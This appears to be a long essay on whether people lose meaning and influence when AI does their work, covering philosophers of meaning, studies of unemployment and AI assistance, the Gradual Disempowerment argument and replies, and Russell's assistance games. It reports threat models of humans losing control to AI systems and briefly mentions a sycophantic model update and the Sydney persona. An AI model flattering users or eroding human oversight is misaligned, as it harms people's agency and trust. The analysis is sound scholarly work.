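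Vashti is busy and mostly content. To say that she has lost something, Russell needs an account of meaning in which a contented person can be wrong about her own life.

### Love, worth and the result machine

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues that meaning arises when a person loves something worthy of love and engages with it actively. On this account, happily doing crosswords all day doesn't qualify because crosswords aren't a worthy object, and neither does valuable work that bores the person doing it. Admiring a worthy thing from a distance isn't enough either, because a person has to create, protect, promote, honour or otherwise actively affirm it.

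Vashti does badly by this standard, since a celebrated lecturer in her world warns people against first-hand ideas and they mostly exchange commentary on commentary. Machines that did everything well would not make worthy objects less worthy, though. Bach's suites would be as good as ever, and a cellist who plays them in her kitchen honours them even if a machine plays them better. Protecting and promoting things would be harder, because those activities aim at a result and a person's help might add nothing to it. Wolf's account therefore implies a partial loss of meaning, greatest for people who care about getting something done.

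In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a tank in which electrodes can give a person any experience she likes, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that it isn't real. He expects most people to refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things as well as feel that they have done them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't make.

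Nozick's "result machine", a less famous device from the same passage as the tank, is a much better model of helpful AI, which needn't deceive anyone. It produces in the world any result that its user would have produced, such as a novel or a cure for a disease. Nozick still finds such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us", and suggests that people want to live actively, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

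This is an appeal to intuition, and people's intuitions about the tank depend on how the question is worded. Felipe De Brigard told people that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. In the versions that said little or nothing bad about life outside, about half chose to stay, which suggests that people are reluctant to plug in partly because they prefer the life they already have. Nozick's later discussion of the machine, from 1989, doesn't depend entirely on what people choose. He says that contact with reality matters whether or not anyone wants it, and that people want it because it matters, but he offers little argument to readers who don't already agree. His example of parents is more persuasive, since few would wish their child a lifetime of satisfaction that rested on friends who only pretended to admire her work.

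### The achievement gap

Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, retired in November 2019. He had lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo three years earlier, and he said he could no longer be at the top even if he became number one. Danaher and Nyholm open *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020) with his despair. They use Wolf's account of meaning and argue that achievement is an important part of meaning, especially at work.

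They judge an achievement by the value of what the person produced, how much of the result was due to her rather than luck, how much effort and time she put in, and whether she did it voluntarily. None of these is decisive alone. An opera can still count as an achievement if Mozart wrote it with little effort, as he may have done, and so can a marathon that someone was forced to run at gunpoint.

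Automation can damage the first three even for people who keep their jobs. A worker who maintains the machines is useful but, like a member of a musician's road crew, doesn't give the performance. An Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by software has no planning to do and no room for ingenuity. People who direct machines do best, but there are few such jobs, and even the programmers of AlphaGo didn't choose its moves. Danaher and Nyholm argue that putting more effort into a less valuable contribution is still a loss. This is their answer to an Uber driver who might object that his work has become harder, since he drives longer hours for less money.

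Lee's case doesn't fit their theory well. They regard his victories as neither good nor bad for the world, so AlphaGo can't have lowered the value of what he produced. His games against other people still took all his skill and effort, and he played them by choice. He lost the ambition to be the best player, human or machine. Sprinters have never had the equivalent ambition, because cheetahs are faster, and they don't seem to miss it.

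The theory is more convincing about work that serves someone else. The retired bridge engineer from the first section could once say that people crossed the river because of her. If a machine would otherwise have quickly designed a better bridge, her design adds nothing to what the town would have had without her. A gap in one occupation needn't mean fewer achievements overall, since automation also lets people do new things, as over a third of the Microsoft developers reported. But that reply holds only if people still do some things better than machines.

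Danaher and Nyholm suggest several remedies. Employers could give people more autonomy and the chance to master new skills, or let them add a human touch, as one American furniture company does by finishing every piece with hand-drawn artwork. Workers could also take pride in what their team achieves. All three remedies sound hollow if the person's own part is trivial, as Danaher and Nyholm partly admit. Finally, they suggest looking for achievement outside work, in hobbies, sport, art and family projects, but add that machines may open achievement gaps there too.

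### Games as the work of utopia

Bernard Suits, a philosopher of sport, defended a life of play in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole. She could carry it there, but the rules forbid that efficient method, and she accepts them because they make golf possible.

Suits then imagines a utopia in which machines supply every need, including answers to every scientific question. Someone could still build a house, but since he could have one at once by asking, his carpentry has become a game. Science has become a game for the same reason. Suits concludes that game-playing is what would make such a life worth living, and that people work to reach a condition where they could spend all their time on it.

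He gives the best objection to this himself. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the people of utopia decide that their lives are worthless if they are only playing. They can't bear for their efforts to be unnecessary, so they persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that problems solved long ago need solving again.

Danaher accepts much of Suits's picture. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that most workers should welcome the end of paid work, which is bad for them because it puts them under other people's control, takes over their time and is often insecure. He is less positive about machines also taking over science and the solving of moral problems. His preferred response is a "virtual utopia", a life built around games and other activities in which little of wider importance is at stake, whether or not they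 involve virtual-reality headsets. The skills, friendships and virtues that people develop in these activities would still be real.

*Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* agrees with Danaher about the achievement gap but rejects his game-like solution, in which play could be the centre of a jobless life. Like Danaher, the paper holds that such a life could be good. It argues that a life without paid work loses some sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough through others.

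### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work and people fill their days with leisure, from deep redundancy, in which most leisure loses its point as well. There is no reason to go to the gym if a pill gives the same health, or to shop if a machine can choose what you like better than you can. Even the point of much parenting becomes doubtful if a machine is better at soothing and teaching the child.

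Bostrom still thinks such a life could be very good. People would continue to have pleasure and rich experiences, such as appreciating beauty, and they could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, which are goals they take on to have something to strive for. Their traditions and ties to others would give them some purposes they hadn't simply made up. For example, a person may have promised to do something herself, or her friends may want her to do it rather than a machine.

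In Bostrom's world people could also alter their own minds, so anyone who found life pointless could stop finding it so. Richard Taylor imagined merciful gods who implant in Sisyphus a desire to roll stones, so that he is happy with the same task. On Wolf's account this adds no meaning to his life, because the stones are still worthless. Altering one's own mind this way also resembles the preference shifts discussed earlier, except that the person might choose the change herself. Whether that choice is autonomous probably depends on what else she could have chosen.

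### Can a chosen difficulty replace a real need?

Danaher and Nyholm say that nobody earns extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and that finding an easier way can itself be an achievement. This need not defeat Suits's view that games consist of unnecessary difficulty. A mountaineer who refuses a helicopter lift isn't adding difficulty to the task of standing on a summit, because she wants to have climbed it, and a helicopter can't give her that. By contrast, a surgeon who turned off a reliable machine because he enjoyed the challenge would be adding difficulty that is no use to his patient, who wants to be well.

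Chosen difficulty can therefore replace need when doing the activity is part of what a person wants, but not when the point was to help somebody and a machine would help them more. The engineer, for example, could find a purpose in a competition for bridges designed without AI. She would lose little if she loved solving the design problem, but if she loved seeing people cross her bridges, the competition wouldn't replace that.

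Unlike a farmer with hungry animals, people who choose a difficulty can also give it up when it becomes unpleasant. Some players solve this by making promises. A relay runner who stays in bed lets down three teammates who need her, even though nobody needed the race. Much ordinary obligation might survive in this form, inside activities that are optional as a whole. It is hard to say how much it would feel like obligation does now, because today's relay runners all have other purposes in their lives.

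Another problem is that many of the best games and arts become rewarding only after years of practice. A child who takes up the cello plays badly for a long time. If Russell is right about step 4, the generation with the greatest need for absorbing hobbies may lack the patience to learn them.

### Being wanted by someone

Wolf's examples of love offer a reply that has nothing to do with games. She visits her brother in hospital, helps a friend move house, and stays up all night sewing a butterfly costume for her daughter. She does these things for the sake of people she loves, not out of duty or for her own benefit, and none of these people needs her to produce anything the economy counts.

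Capable machines would affect these examples differently. A robot could carry the friend's sofa downstairs, and hardly anyone would miss doing it. The brother wants his sister to visit, so a machine couldn't take her place even if it were better at conversation. The costume is the difficult case, because Wolf wants its wings to stand out at a good angle to please her daughter. If a machine could make better wings, her love seems to give her a reason to let it.

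Her daughter may still prefer the crooked wings her mother made. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) provides some evidence from the maker's side. In three experiments with 651 people in Britain and the United States, people felt less authentic about creative work they had done with AI than about work they had done without it. They also felt that the work done with AI contained less of their love, and this statistically accounted for part of the difference in authenticity, even after allowing for effort, uniqueness, quality and how expensive the work seemed. This analysis can't establish that putting in less love made people feel less authentic, but it suggests that people make things for others partly to put something of themselves into them.

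Care is the strongest reply to Russell, because the person being cared for often wants a particular human being. But looking after someone consists largely of small useful acts, like cooking and remembering appointments, and a relationship might weaken if machines did them all. People might also come to prefer machines as company. Angela's chatbot, which she called her big sister, filled a place that was already empty. If it had replaced relatives who were still in her life, they would have lost something too.

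### What unemployment can and can't tell us

The classic study of life without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed at the start of the Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied it in the early 1930s, when most of its families had nobody in work. Even with so much free time, the men struggled to say what they had done all day. Loans from the village library fell by about half, although borrowing had become free. The men walked slowly and kept stopping in the street, while the women, who still had households to run, walked faster.

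The villagers were also very poor, which could explain some of what looks like enfeeblement. Many lived on small benefits that ran out, and the families that coped best had the highest incomes per head. A man who is worried about food may stop reading novels for reasons other than lack of purpose. Unemployment also carries the stigma of having failed at something that others manage. In Russell's future, machines would produce plenty, and nobody would have a job to be ashamed of lacking. The misery of unemployed people is therefore a poor estimate of how people would feel there.

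To examine the stigma of unemployment, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed unemployed Germans who reached retirement. Retirement changed little about how these people spent their days and didn't make them richer, but their satisfaction with life rose markedly once they could call themselves retired. People who retired from a job showed no comparable change. Much of what hurts about unemployment seems to be falling short of what others expect.

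An experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh provides evidence to the contrary. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to receive paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither. Work improved their psychological well-being substantially more than money alone, and about two-thirds of those who worked were willing to continue for a while without pay. Because the money was equal, lost income can't explain the difference. However, the refugees had very little else to do, and people with hobbies and the freedom to travel might value a job less. The work may also have raised the refugees' standing among their neighbours.

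Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a daily structure, contact with others outside the family, shared goals, status and regular activity. If she was right, a society without jobs would have to supply these things some other way. But only shared goals have much to do with purpose, and a choir that met every morning might provide most of the rest.

### Retirement and unearned income

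Retired people are closer to Russell's future in one respect, because people don't look down on them for not working. Ayse Yemiscigil and colleagues (2021) used the ages when Americans become eligible for a state pension to separate the effect of retiring from the reasons people retire. On average, people's sense of purpose rose after they retired. The gains were mostly among poorer people who had disliked their jobs, which fits Danaher's view that much paid work gives people little to live for.

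Studies of lottery winners provide evidence about how unearned money affects people. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed Swedish winners 5 to 22 years after their win and found that large prizes had a lasting positive effect on life satisfaction. Other research on Swedish winners found that they reduced their work only modestly. So unearned money doesn't seem to ruin people, at least in Sweden. But most prizes were too small to support someone for life, and studying winners who keep their jobs can't tell us how people would live if there were no jobs.

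All these people also lived in societies that still needed human labour. A retired nurse can volunteer at an understaffed hospital, and she can look back on forty years in which patients depended on her. Someone born after machines had taken over nursing could do neither.

### Motivation after working with AI

The direct evidence about AI concerns short tasks. In four experiments published in 2025, Suqing Wu and colleagues had about 3,500 people write things like emails, Facebook posts and performance reviews. Some used ChatGPT for their first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) reports that intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake, fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20% among people who went from working with AI to working without it. The researchers thought these people had felt less in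 charge of the work and so less connected to it.

If help from a machine makes unaided effort duller, people will be less inclined to take up the difficulties that Suits recommends. But few people write performance reviews for pleasure, and the drop may only reflect the disappointment of returning to a chore, like washing up by hand after using a dishwasher. Carson and colleagues compared creative work done with and without AI, and people reported more intrinsic motivation and more positive feelings about the work done alone. Together, the two results suggest that AI could make people less willing to do routine tasks unaided, but that they might still want to work without it when the work expresses who they are. No experiment has yet followed the same people through both kinds of work for long enough to find out.

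Persistence matters more directly to step 4, since nobody learns a hard skill without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5, which they lost without warning for the last three problems. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or answering wrongly.

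In the first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped 20% compared with 11%. The comparison was unfair, because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, who could get their answers from the machine. A second experiment excluded people by an unaided test at the start instead:

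| Group in the second experiment | People | Solved, last three problems | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI throughout | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Had access to AI, all | 308 | 71% | 10% |
| – mainly asked it for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| – asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| – didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

The gap in solving shrank to 6 points, and the gap in skipping could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer among people who had mainly asked for answers, but they chose to use the assistant that way and may have been less patient to begin with. Liu and colleagues are right to be cautious about generalising from 15 minutes of fraction problems to a lifetime.

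Their control group also provides a little evidence against Russell. People who worked alone attempted about nine out of ten problems, even though nobody needed the answers and they could have skipped every problem for the same pay. But they had grown up in schools that reward effort, and a researcher had asked them to do their best.

### Meaning in jobs that include AI

Research on employees is more encouraging than the laboratory results, at least for people who keep a real part in the work. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* finds that working with AI can support people's motivation by making their work feel more meaningful and making them more confident in their creativity. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found their work more meaningful when they treated AI as a teammate, took part in decisions and remained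 accountable for the outcome.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that a passive role in the early stages of creative work can lower both satisfaction and quality, and that better writers may suffer more from being left out. Carson and colleagues cite a similar finding that experts who used AI lost more of their sense of ownership and agency than novices did. Danaher and Nyholm would expect the most skilled people to lose the most.

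Employers can use such findings to decide how to divide a job between a person and a machine. The findings are of limited use for predicting life after jobs, because the arrangements that protect meaning all give the person something that matters to decide. If the machine would decide better, an employer could keep her in charge only by accepting worse results, or by letting her believe that her approval counts when it doesn't, which Nozick's parents wouldn't want for their child.

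### Children who grow up unneeded

Russell's argument is ultimately about children, but nearly all the evidence concerns adults who learned their skills when they expected to need them. The closest precedent may be families rich enough that several generations never had to work. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that most people would one day have little work to do. He thought most of the idle rich had failed badly at finding something to do with themselves, but he was more hopeful about everyone else, once they had had practice.

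The precedent is less gloomy than Keynes made it sound. Charles Darwin never needed a salary, but his family expected a great deal of him, and no other scientist had yet published the answer to the question he was working on. Children in the future Russell describes could also have families that expect a great deal of them. But they would grow up knowing that a machine could answer any question they might choose to work on, and no generation has yet tried to raise curious children under that condition.

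## Can people lose influence over society even if each machine does its job?

Children who grow up unneeded could still have money, votes and legal rights. These might not have much effect, whether or not the children found a purpose.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without people's work, attention and consent. If machines replace that participation, much of the pressure to serve people disappears, and people slowly lose influence over all three. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They think it could become permanent, and might even end in extinction. (Situational disempowerment, by contrast, concerns individuals.)

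The objective here is an institution's, such as profit or growth. Suppose a company buys an accounting system that has no hidden fault and does exactly what its users ask. The accounts are faultless, and the company dismisses most of its accountants. A better system would only have put more accountants out of work. Christiano's slow failure, by contrast, begins with AI systems that lack intent alignment.

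### Why it has helped people to be needed

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying. A café owner who wants customers has to sell coffee they like, and the customers can pay because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that about 60% of national income goes to labour. They think this unplanned influence matters more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen an economy without it.

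Competition could take away people's influence over the economy. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions has higher costs and moves more slowly than a rival that lets machines decide, so it loses business. Training a person takes years, whereas copying software takes only computing power. Expectations speed this up, because a student who expects machines to do all translation has little reason to learn a language, and employers have little reason to teach her. As machines take over work, households lose wages and have less to spend. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people, so this argument holds only if machines can do the rest too.

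People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Suppose they direct 90% of an economy's spending, and their spending grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 50 years, they are 2.7 times as rich but direct only about 2% of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machine-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

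Ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. This has limited how harmful a culture's ideas can become, because a belief that ruined everyone who adopted it tended to die out with their community. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, which might let an idea spread even as the people who believe it do badly.

The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But the harm was small, and people did much to spread the character because they found it fascinating. The case shows that machines can help preserve a cultural pattern, but it does not show that the pattern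 could survive without a human audience.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as police and soldiers. A ruler who treats the population badly risks losing revenue, and also risks mutiny, since soldiers have families among the people they might have to shoot at. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a ruler could ignore a protest with much less risk of either.

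### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

The best evidence in the paper concerns rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Kulveit and colleagues treat them as a preview of states that get their revenue from AI profits.

Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no sign that relying on oil made them less democratic in the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appears from the 1970s on, when governments took control of their oil industries. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Oil money seems more dangerous where institutions are already weak.

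Rulers who need people also have a reason to control them. Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that states often expanded primary education after mass violence to teach obedience.

A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later post by Kulveit, objected that modern economies support a great many people who produce nothing they can sell. Another commenter answered that workers care about relatives who can't work, but added that societies have sometimes treated such people with extreme cruelty. Pensioners do well in many democracies because they vote, and because younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, people would still have the vote, but no workers would be left to support them out of affection or foresight.

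Economic usefulness is therefore one of several protections. The argument can still hold, but anyone making it must also show that the other protections would fail.

### When each repair depends on another

Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025) describes how people tend to answer the argument. When told that workers may lose their economic power, they say the state will redistribute income. When told that the state may stop needing its citizens, they say democratic culture will restrain it. When told that culture may drift, they propose a law or a subsidy. Each answer is reasonable on its own but relies on an institution that is itself coming to need people less.

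Solving one problem can worsen another, and redistribution is the clearest case. Citizens have some influence over a government that depends on their taxes, but if they come to depend on its payments instead, the government gains influence over them. Similarly, a government that has the power to protect people from manipulative AI content can also decide what they may read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help limit the power of officials, but if machines had already shaped what voters believe, it would also give those machines more influence over the state.

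*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) asks why the three systems wouldn't keep one another in order, given that they start out serving people reasonably well. The paper it criticises shows that one system's influence on another can spread harm, but the same influence can also spread repairs.

A toy calculation shows how both sides could be right. In it, people's influence over the economy and their influence over the state each have a score from 0 to 100. Every year, automation removes 4 points from each score, and each system restores points to the other equal to 5% of its own score. When both scores are 100, each system restores 5 points, which more than covers the loss. At 80, the losses and gains balance. At 70, each restores only 3.5 points, so both scores fall, and they fall faster every year. If automation removed 6 points a year, even scores of 100 would fall. The two sides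 disagree about how quickly automation removes influence compared with how quickly the two systems restore it, and nobody has measured either rate.

### Could ownership, votes and law be enough?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, everything they produce goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition from cheap new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax anything they earned above that. A commenter defending the paper it responds to objected that the wage argument would also imply that companies can never grow, since competition drives down their profits too.

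Suppose 100 people produce 100 units a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to the ten people who own all the capital. Machines then take over all the work and triple output, so the owners receive 300. A 20% tax would raise 60 units, enough to replace all the lost wages. But the other 90 people could no longer demand a share by withholding their work, and would depend on their votes and the owners' goodwill.

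Kulveit replied to the critic that property and taxation both depend on the state's willingness to enforce the rules, so relying on them means relying more on the state. The critic answered that property already depends completely on the state. Another respondent seems to have supplied the missing step. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. The state would have the same power to take things away, but people would have less to fall back on.

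One of the critic's suggestions would reduce people's dependence on yearly payments. The state would give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then own an income instead of applying for one. They would still need courts to protect it, as well as access to the right investments. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Another commenter noted that such rules hold back AI investors at least as much, so they would probably concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest.

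The critic also expects people with money to keep their influence over culture, because they will choose what to watch and read, and because others will copy people who are visibly flourishing. Kulveit objects that this takes people's wants as given, when culture largely forms them. A commenter noted that the French court read Voltaire, who was hostile to aristocrats, because few writers on its own side were as witty. The commenter thought AI might end this kind of shortage. Even if groups hostile to human interests paid for 99% of the content, the other 1% might be just as entertaining, and people could choose the side they preferred.

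People can also keep formal power but lose the influence that came with it. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, which collects revenue in the King's name although the King has little say in how much it collects or who spends it. Another commenter pointed out that this is a poor example of losing power gradually and unnoticed, since Charles I was executed and James II deposed before later kings accepted a smaller role. People might also fight to keep their votes and property, but a state with automated police would have an easier time defeating them than Charles had against Parliament.

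The vote is the best of these protections, because people don't have to be useful to have one. If most citizens lost their wages, they could outvote the owners of the machines while elections still had some effect. They would also have a strong reason to act early, before a government could do without their cooperation. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that the tools of economics, public choice (the economic study of politics) and law make bad long-run futures look less likely. But it also says that liberal institutions will need updating, perhaps radically, to include AIs and other new kinds of actor.

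Kulveit and colleagues also propose legal limits, such as human oversight of important decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They regard these mostly as stopgaps. Companies have a reason to get around rules that cost them a lot, and a country that enforces such rules alone may fall behind one that doesn't. These difficulties are real, but they also apply to most taxes and labour laws, many of which countries have kept for a century.

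### Whom would a loyal assistant serve?

If everyone had a truthful and highly capable AI adviser, people could see the danger coming and agree on a response. The critic thinks this would be easiest for the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, because they will deal with one another repeatedly and none of them wants to lose control. He grants that most people might lose power to this small group, but he finds it hard to see how the group itself would lose power unless its AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued something other than what people wanted.

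Kulveit answers that people are unlikely to each have a powerful AI of their own. Companies and governments will build AI to serve the institution, and the people nominally in charge of an institution often serve it more than they control it. If a government's AI served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it recommended. If it served the president personally, the country would be heading toward dictatorship. The critic asked why officials wouldn't notice and change the system's goals, or why an AI that served the state wouldn't protect the state's people, since that is one of the state's stated aims.

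One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders may see the danger and accept it anyway. Someone might take a deal that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left everything to his AI. Each person who took it would put pressure on the rest to match him. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to share the gains, and no division is obviously right.

When the critic tried to make the best case for the paper, he added two more obstacles. First, one country's AI could confirm that another's will keep a promise only by inspecting its code and training data, which the second country would refuse to show to a machine it has no reason to trust. Second, companies may know how to build truthful advisers and still sell flattering ones because customers like them better. OpenAI's sycophantic update, for example, did well in user tests before its release. The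 critic found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he doubted that competition would favour flattery so strongly that no warning got through.

His rough guess, after a couple of days of thought, was that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The two sides differ less than it may seem about the prospects of ordinary people, because a nurse who has lost her wages and whose vote no longer counts has been disempowered whether a few hundred owners hold the power or nobody does.

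### Does handing over decisions reduce agency?

The critic also denies that handing decisions to machines is bad in itself. He argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that aligned machines might get them more of what they want than they could get alone. He would be right if agency meant only getting good results, but it also includes choosing among real options and affecting what happens. Someone who gets good results from a process she can't alter has less agency in this sense.

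Much depends on whether people can take back the decisions they hand to machines. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to overrule a machine, the means to replace it, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. An argument for permanent loss has to show how each of these would fail. For example, a town that uses a machine to run its buses can go back to human managers if it still has people who know the job, but after thirty years it may have none.

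Richard Ngo raises a related concern in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026). By autonomy he means roughly not relying on others, which he measures by whether a person or group could survive and pursue its plans even if others turned hostile. This is closer to independence than to acting on one's own values. He argues that the short-term gains from efficiency are easy to count, while the longer-term benefits of independence are hard to capture in economic frameworks. For example, a country that buys all its grain abroad saves money every year until a supplier cuts it off. Readers objected that economists have absorbed much social and political thinking since the 1970s. Economists can put a price on the risk of a grain embargo, but it is harder to price the loss of a population's ability to resist its own government, because that ability has no market and may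 not matter for decades.

### Has machine labour begun to displace people?

Several readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted less abstraction. One commenter asked for more concrete scenarios and clearer empirical claims, and another wanted a detailed picture of how a state might look in five years. Kulveit suspects that some people avoid the argument because their jobs or research fields give them no reason to take it up. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the argument is right.

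Employment is the easiest part to check, though the findings differ. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the most exposed occupations saw no such fall. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for shocks that hit whole firms, and when they left out technology companies.

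Also in 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots to official records of pay and hours. Many of these workers used chatbots, often with their employers' encouragement. The researchers found effects close to zero on earnings and hours, and could rule out average changes of more than a percent or two.

Both results could be right. The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, a group that excludes graduates nobody hired. Its data also ended earlier, and the two countries have different labour markets. But the American result compares occupations, so something other than AI that hurt young programmers and customer service workers after 2022 could explain part of it. Employers might also have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work, even though it couldn't yet.

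Even if AI caused the whole American gap, a shortage of first jobs in some occupations is very different from an economy that doesn't need people. Labour's share of national income is more relevant to the argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable for over a century, but some official measures show an American decline that began around 2000, long before chatbots, so a further fall would need careful study before anyone could blame AI.

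Rising wages don't refute the argument either, because wages could rise whether or not people stay useful indefinitely. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a time as machines make the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse shortly before full automation. A better early sign would be whether people who lose one kind of work keep finding other kinds that machines can't do as cheaply.

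### What 272 experts expected

With so little direct evidence, researchers have asked experts for their opinions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on 24 risks, including the loss of human agency and autonomy. They used a three-round Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's, and may then change their own.

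For each risk, the experts spread their probabilities across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democratic norms. The experts gave one set of estimates assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, and another assuming that they took practical steps to reduce the risks.

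The experts did not rank loss of agency among the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual. With practical steps in place, they gave every risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe and five risks more than 10%. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its chance was between 5% and 10%. Two processes that Kulveit and colleagues describe were in the top five for expected severity under business as usual: competition between developers or states, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe, and the centralisation of power. Inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% even with practical steps.

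Saeri and colleagues say that these figures summarise what the experts believed and aren't calibrated against how often such things happen. The 95% interval around the figure for competition, from 12.0% to 21.6%, reflects the uncertainty in the panel's average, but the whole panel could still be wrong in the same direction. The financial threshold for a catastrophe, a loss of $100 billion, is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so an expert could expect such a loss without expecting anyone to lose control of society.

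The totals also look high. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. The risks overlap heavily, so the experts needn't have believed the total was that high, but it is a reason not to read a single 5% too literally. The survey also covered only the years to 2030. Someone who expected people to lose their influence in the thirty years after that could have given the loss of agency a low rating and still agreed with every step of the argument.

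## Would a machine that is uncertain about its objective protect agency?

Taxes, votes and laws act on the institutions that use machines. Russell would change the machines themselves, so that they stop assuming they know what people want. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes three principles for building them, which he repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
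2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean a ranking of complete futures, including their risks, so a woman's preferences cover her grandchildren's lives as well as what she eats for lunch. Behaviour here includes what people ask for, permit, build and leave undone. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggests that a machine could form an initial estimate of human preferences partly by reading books, then refine it for each person it encounters.

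Uncertainty changes what a machine does only if the machine can learn more. Otherwise, as Russell points out, it can average over the possibilities and treat the average as a fixed objective. Suppose the scheduling assistant thinks there is an even chance that the woman's free time matters as much as her work or her exercise, and an even chance that it doesn't matter at all. If the assistant can't ask her, it gives free time half weight and leaves her 2.4 of her 12 hours. If it asks and she says that free time matters, it leaves her four hours. But if its designers never listed free time among the things she might care about, it has no reason to ask, and it schedules all 12 hours for work and exercise.

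### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, turned these ideas into what researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, who both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a probability for each possible θ, which it updates as it observes the human's actions. Both try to maximise the discounted sum of rewards.

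The machine doesn't take on the person's tastes, because the reward is hers. If she makes coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her a cup, but it shouldn't want one itself.

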